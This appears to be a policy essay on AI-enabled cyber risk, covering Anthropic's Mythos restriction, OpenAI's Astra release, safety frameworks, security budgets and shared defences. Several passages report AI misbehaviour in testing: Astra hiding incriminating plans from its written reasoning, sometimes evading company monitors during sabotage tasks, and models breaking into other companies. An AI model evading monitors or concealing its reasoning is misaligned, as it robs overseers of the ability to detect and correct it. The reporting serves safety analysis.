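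### The restriction of Mythos

Anthropic imposed its best-known cyber safeguards without a formal cyber threshold. In April 2026, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access to selected organisations that secure critical software through Project Glasswing. The evidence at that point came mainly from Anthropic's own tests, such as the one on Firefox flaws.

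Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February. None of the changes it lists between that version and July's concerns cyberattacks, so the main table probably had no cyber entry in April either. The restriction shows that a company can respond to a threat its framework leaves out. But such a response depends heavily on the company's judgement, and another developer with the same test results could have released the model.

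By June, the outside research group Epoch AI had examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. The jump supports Anthropic's caution, because Halstead and Righetti think the ability to build exploits is what most potential worm-makers lack.

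On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. For this release the company had to judge how well its filters worked, whereas in April the question had been how dangerous the model was. Some useful evidence came only later, when Anthropic found that the filters would have blocked its three main break-ins.

Filters also hinder defenders, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 cybersecurity requests come from defenders and ten come from attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 20% of the defenders' will stop nine harmful requests and 198 legitimate ones.

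According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most cyber work, while security professionals who pass its checks can apply for one of three levels of access. This helps defenders who can get approval, but a small organisation without security staff may find it harder to apply. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that Mythos's capabilities had prompted regulatory scrutiny and that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on the model on 3 September.

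### The first model to cross OpenAI's highest threshold

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day, after concluding that the model had reached Critical. The company had expected its models to improve quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that their score on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High.

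OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had firmer evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. The model had also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

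The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this counts as a halt is debatable. OpenAI could argue that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out that the model was Critical, and that it was specifying the safeguards while work continued. A critic could reply that a rule is most needed when the evidence is uncertain, and that OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later.

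According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The safeguards also improved on earlier ones, with Astra refusing 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, failed attempts might get the attacker's account banned, and OpenAI also has other filters and restricts access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

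OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. A safeguard that was adequate at release could therefore become less adequate as models improve, and a single test at the threshold wouldn't show this.

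### Who should set the limits

Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue that developers have taken over the decision of how much risk to accept, which belongs to the public. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risks of a technology and leave others to decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

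AI developers make their own decisions about safeguards. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards and the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, overseen by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, normally make the final decision.

Khlaaf and West also object that developers borrow the language of safety engineering without its discipline. In engineering, a safety case must show that a system meets a preset limit for a particular use in a defined setting. Engineers often express such limits as failure rates. At the strictest of four standard levels, a safety system may fail between 0.001% and 0.01% of the times it is needed, compared with between 1% and 10% at the loosest.

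Astra's failure to refuse 8.5% of the test requests would fall in the loosest band. The comparison is partly unfair to OpenAI, because the tests were deliberate attacks and refusal is only one of several safeguards. But it illustrates the criticism, since an engineer would want to know the acceptable failure rate before testing began, whereas OpenAI's standard is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

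Developers reply that nobody yet knows enough to write such limits. A general-purpose model is used in many settings, and a test that is useful this year may be too easy next year. Anthropic's earlier policies listed controls for each level of risk, but the company found them too rigid for future models. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. This lets developers use better evidence as it arrives, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a company has failed.

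Anthropic also argues that one company can't keep the world safe by itself. If it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose influence. The first version of its policy included a commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The current version requires a delay only in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. The argument has some force, but every developer, including the least careful, can use it to justify continuing.

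Anthropic and OpenAI accept part of the criticism. Anthropic writes that the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must justify their models' safety and whether their arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to set security requirements and strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. Since Khlaaf and West wrote, SB 53 has become law, and legislators have decided how much harm counts as a catastrophe but not how likely that harm may be before a developer has to stop.

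Companies sometimes do more than their policies require. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next model in November to strengthen its safeguards, and that its chief executive said the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory. But companies can also relax their own rules. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approach the current version's limits. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that work in July, which OpenAI disputes. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them change a threshold if they publish the new version and explain why.

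## How organisations and governments divide effort between the two kinds of threat

Frontier safety frameworks apply only to the companies that build the most capable models. Hospitals, banks and retailers that use AI decide for themselves what to spend on security. A retailer will pay to prevent a leak because it bears much of the cost. It has little reason to pay to prevent a pandemic or a worldwide outage, since its spending would hardly change the odds and nearly all the benefit would go to others. Preventing such disasters therefore falls mainly to AI developers and governments.

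Governments can't do their part alone. Private companies own and run most critical infrastructure in the United States, and outside a few areas they don't have to cooperate with the government, according to *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a commentary from the Washington research organisation CSIS. The success of a large attack on power or payments therefore depends partly on what thousands of companies spend on ordinary security.

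### What drives security budgets

The research firm IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 500 US security executives for a 2026 report on budgets. Of these executives, 69% chose AI as a focus for new money, more than chose any other area (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*). *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) describes AI as the top priority of about seven in ten, but *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (Hinton, 2026) reports that executives could choose several priorities.

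Budgets grew by 5% on average, but 45% of executives reported no change and 10% reported cuts, so more than half had no new money to allocate. Venture-backed companies averaged 14% growth, while government bodies and nonprofits averaged 1%. Public bodies and nonprofits run many American hospitals and water systems, so spending is growing slowest in some of the places where an attack could do the most harm.

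Among executives whose budgets grew, 48% cited greater business or operational risk as a reason, and only 3% cited a major breach in their industry. If real breaches in the same industry rarely lead to larger budgets, hypothetical catastrophes probably do so even less often.

AI has its own line in these budgets, at 3% of spending. Jones gives typical budgets of about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of up to $100 million, and more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. At 3%, the smaller company would spend $30,000 a year on AI, less than the salary of one specialist. The true share is probably higher, because 38% of organisations pay for AI security out of their IT, data or innovation budgets. The AI line also covers both AI tools that defend the company and protection for the AI it already uses.

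Gartner forecasts that worldwide spending on securing AI will grow by 68.7% to almost $4.8 billion in 2027, according to *Global market for securing AI likely to reach $4.8 billion in 2027* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. That is still about 1% of what GovAI estimates cybercrime costs each year.

Other surveys suggest stronger growth in security spending. The consulting firm BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders around the world and found that spending rose by 12% in 2025, three times the American figure for that year. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap. Forecasts, including PwC's finding that most leaders expect an increase, call for more caution. In the American survey, 64% expected their budgets to grow in 2027, but only 45% had received an increase in 2026.

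### When the larger threat should not get the next dollar

Suppose a city has $3 million to spend on protecting its hospitals. Ordinary breaches cost the hospitals an expected $20 million a year. A large attack that shut every hospital at once would harm the whole city, and its expected cost is also $20 million a year. The table shows how much expected loss each additional million spent would prevent.

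| | Spent on breaches | Spent on the large attack |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Second $1 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Third $1 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |

The city prevents the most losses, $10.5 million, by spending $2 million on breaches and $1 million on the large attack. Spending all $3 million on breaches would prevent $9 million in losses, and spending it all on the large attack would prevent $6 million.

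Suppose new intelligence raises the expected cost of the large attack to $26 million, so that it ranks first. If the same measures prevent the same proportion of the loss, the second million spent on preventing the attack would prevent $2.6 million in losses. The second million spent on breaches would still prevent more, at $3 million, so the best split stays the same. It would change only if the attack's expected cost passed $30 million. Besides ranking the threats by expected loss, the city therefore has to know how much of each loss its spending can prevent.

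A measure that works against both threats can be better than the best specialised one. Suppose $1 million spent on recovery plans would prevent $2.8 million in losses from breaches and $2.4 million from the large attack. The total of $5.2 million is higher than any figure in the table, even though other measures would prevent more losses from each threat separately. But if the hospitals would bear only a tenth of the cost of the large attack, the plans would be worth about $3 million to them, and they would buy the $5 million breach measure first.

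### Which defences serve both aims

Many of the most useful defences do work against both kinds of threat, at least when the disaster is a cyberattack.

| Defence | Mainly for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | both | a thief and a worm can use the same flaw |
| Access limits for agents | both | a tricked assistant can't send files it can't open, and a rogue agent can't misuse controls it can't reach |
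| Logging | both | staff can notice a slow theft or an agent that exceeds its task |
| Isolation | both | an intruder in one system can't easily reach the next |
| Recovery plans | both | backups help after an attack on one firm or on thousands |
| Data classification and leak filters | breaches | they keep records private but don't keep services running |
| Monitoring of employees' chatbot use | breaches | the usual danger is that staff paste in confidential data |
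| Tests for dangerous capabilities | disasters | they show whether a model could help with weapons or mass attacks, not whether a shop's assistant leaks |
| Protection of model weights from states | disasters | a stolen model could harm people far beyond the developer |
| Screening of DNA orders | disasters | it makes a pathogen harder to build and does nothing for data |

Even the shared defences need different handling for the two threats. Security teams often start by patching the flaws that CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists as under active attack, which is a sensible way to save effort on ordinary breaches. But in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), Jen Easterly, a former head of the agency, warns that defenders of widely used products on the internet have less and less time to wait for confirmation of an attack. Waiting would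 be even worse with a worm that spread as fast as WannaCry.

Logging costs less than most of these measures, yet BCG found that only 23% of companies log or monitor their AI agents. Fewer than 20% can detect prompt injection. Companies with more AI controls were much less likely to report serious harm from attacks on their AI or from leaks to AI tools, though careful companies may also be safer for other reasons. Someone with the authority to act must also read the logs. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach and let the test continue.

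Organisations often assume in their recovery plans that outside services will still be working. A firm hit by ransomware can phone its suppliers and rent computers from a cloud provider, but after a large attack the phones and the cloud might be down too. A plan that covers both cases needs backups that stay offline and procedures staff can follow on paper. These cost more, and a firm that counts only its own likely losses may skip them.

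Companies' new spending addresses both kinds of threat. Holmes reports in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that large companies have significantly raised planned spending on monitoring how employees use AI, and on AI models that find software flaws. The monitoring is mainly a defence against leaks, while the models could also help to stop a worm.

The overlap is much smaller outside cybersecurity. Better patching might prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but it won't stop someone from using a model that anyone can download to help grow a pathogen. A government that relied on security budgets to cover catastrophic risk would therefore leave out biological weapons almost entirely.

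### The August letter

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations published an open letter initiated by OpenAI, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, as did banks and insurers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). The signatories warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months", and that hospitals, water treatment plants and the internet's infrastructure were at risk.

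The signatories want every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as a live incident and to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. They ask security companies to test defences continuously against the strongest AI, and governments to pay for defence at essential services that lack staff or money. They want AI developers to provide model access, training and "significant funding".

The letter focuses on AI as a tool for attackers and covers both routine and catastrophic threats. The signatories fear that services whole communities need could fail, but the weaknesses they list are familiar, such as old bugs, weak passwords and accounts with too many permissions. The letter gives less space to AI as an actor, although the signatories included developers whose models had recently broken into other companies during tests. The signatories also ask developers to make agents' identities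 traceable, which would help victims find out whose agent had attacked them. The letter does not cover biological weapons.

The letter contains no sums or deadlines, so a company can sign it without changing its budget. Many signatories also sell AI models or security products, which the letter encourages others to use. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and least privilege (giving each person or program only the access it needs) requires no new AI product. The signatories propose judging security companies by how many organisations gain protection, how quickly defenders contain attacks, and whether the fixes work. Those measures would also be a better test of the letter.

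### Gold Eagle and the queue of unfixed flaws

AI now finds software flaws faster than people can check them, so volunteers who maintain free software may receive many false or duplicate reports. In July, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to sort these reports, pick out the most dangerous flaws and send fixes to the organisations that need them. The Treasury, the Department of War and CISA run it with industry, using existing powers and resources.

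Gold Eagle addresses flaws in shared software, which could let a criminal gang into one hospital or a worm into thousands. Ranking by danger is more useful here than it was for the city, because the choice is between repairs that may take similar effort. Suppose maintainers can fix 100 of 1,600 known flaws this month, and 20 of the 1,600 could support a worm. If they worked in random order, they would probably fix only one or two of the 20. Fixing the 20 first would take a fifth of the month's capacity.

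Someone still has to write and install the fixes. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, points in the company's *Gold Eagle* to a public dashboard where Anthropic tracks the flaws it has reported. In July the dashboard, which was out of date, showed fixes for only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws, or about 6%. Moussouris also argues that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency can't all fix flaws in the same order. She wants governments to consider making software companies liable for flaws and to pay the maintainers of free software, because voluntary investment hasn't been enough.

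Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports further doubts from experts a month after the launch. Participation is voluntary, and most researchers will keep reporting flaws directly to the software's makers. The centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reports may have too few analysts. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software security company Corridor, said the private sector was already doing the job well. Others said the government could help by telling power companies and hospitals which flaws to deal with first, since it knows more about what foreign states and criminal gangs are targeting.

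A central list of unfixed flaws would also be very attractive to thieves because it could give them material for many attacks at once, much as the leak of the National Security Agency's tools did in 2017. They would still have to turn the reports into working exploits, but AI has made that easier. Gold Eagle could therefore reduce the number of ordinary breaches while slightly raising the chance of a very large attack, unless it protects the list unusually well.

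### Planning for an attack that succeeds

The CSIS commentary deals with what happens if prevention fails. It opens with a scenario for 2030 in which power, banking, phones and transport fail together across the United States. CISA would coordinate the civilian response, but it lacks clear authority to direct other agencies. CSIS recommends giving a lead agency more authority and setting up a physical operations centre where officials from CISA, the Department of Energy, the military and local government could work together when digital communications fail. It also recommends more exercises with private companies and free sharing of threat information.

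These proposals mainly address catastrophic attacks, although shared information would also help with routine ones. The scenario is much more severe than the blackout that GovAI considered very hard to cause. But officials could also use an operations centre after a storm or an accidental failure, which makes it easier to justify even if an attack is unlikely.

CISA is concentrating on large-scale threats. Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, describes a November memo in which the acting director told senior staff to focus on dependencies between infrastructure sectors, significant threats and systemic weaknesses. A single company has little reason to study these dangers. However, Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, reports that the Trump administration cut the agency's staff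 by around a third in 2025, leaving fewer people to do this work.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

If attention is limited, warnings about catastrophe could draw it away from harms that are already happening. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debate about risk.

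Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this charge in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly in the United States, with some in Britain. They read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how much those outcomes would matter.

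The table shows how the existential-risk items changed people's ratings. Figures in bold remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
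| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% level, three or four of them would look significant by chance even if none were true. The drop of 0.42, the only result that supports the charge, narrowly missed significance after correction. It didn't recur in Study 3, which had more participants. Weighting the two results by sample size gives a drop of about 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

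Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever items they had read. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

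But much of the charge concerns legislative time, news coverage and funding, which are scarcer than worry. A person can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them. The control group read nothing, so the comparison couldn't show what happens when an article about extinction replaces one about bias. Study 2 included questions about support for AI policies, but the published analysis concentrates on how people perceived the harms. None of the experiments tracked what legislators, editors or funders did.

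Researchers could test whether concern about catastrophic risk draws money away from other AI harms by checking whether organisations that spend more on the former then spend less on the latter. Security budgets can involve such trade-offs. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*, some organisations fund new AI projects by moving money from existing security work. Most of that money probably goes to routine AI threats, so it isn't evidence that concern about catastrophe is the distraction. The August letter is evidence against distraction, since its signatories used the prospect of large attacks to argue for repairs that would prevent ordinary breaches.

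### What each profession fails to hear

Security professionals answer to employers who worry about ransomware, fines and lost data, and vendors have been selling them supposedly revolutionary AI products for years, so many are quick to dismiss strong claims about AI. Writers on catastrophic risk often assume that a good argument will eventually reach the right people, but they publish where few security staff will see their work and seldom explain what someone who spends all day on routine incidents should do differently.

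Tony UcedaVélez helped create the threat-modelling method PASTA, and his company, VerSprite, signed the August letter. In *The AI Security Letter*, he agrees that AI has made it much cheaper for attackers to study a target, but says most organisations still can't tell what is running on their own systems or what it has permission to do. He says buying an AI security product won't fix that. He thinks AI helps most with unglamorous work, such as checking who has access to what, which many companies do by hand once a quarter or never.

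He also says that a threat model identical to everyone else's isn't a threat model. This is true in the security sense of the term, and it helps explain why a general account of how AI might cause a disaster can seem useless to a defender. A writer on catastrophic risk who wants a hospital to prepare for a worm would do better to start with the hospital's own systems and show which ones would fail.

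UcedaVélez is less convincing when he says that AI multiplies only the skill and intent an attacker already has. Halstead and Righetti's main concern about worms is that AI could supply the one skill most attackers lack. A defender who assumes amateurs will stay harmless could miss a change that is hard to predict from past incidents.

Laws and contracts may do more than arguments to bring the two groups together, because employers pay for what regulators and customers require. A company might start logging its AI agents' actions only to satisfy a privacy rule, but its security staff could use the same logs to spot an agent attacking someone else's servers.
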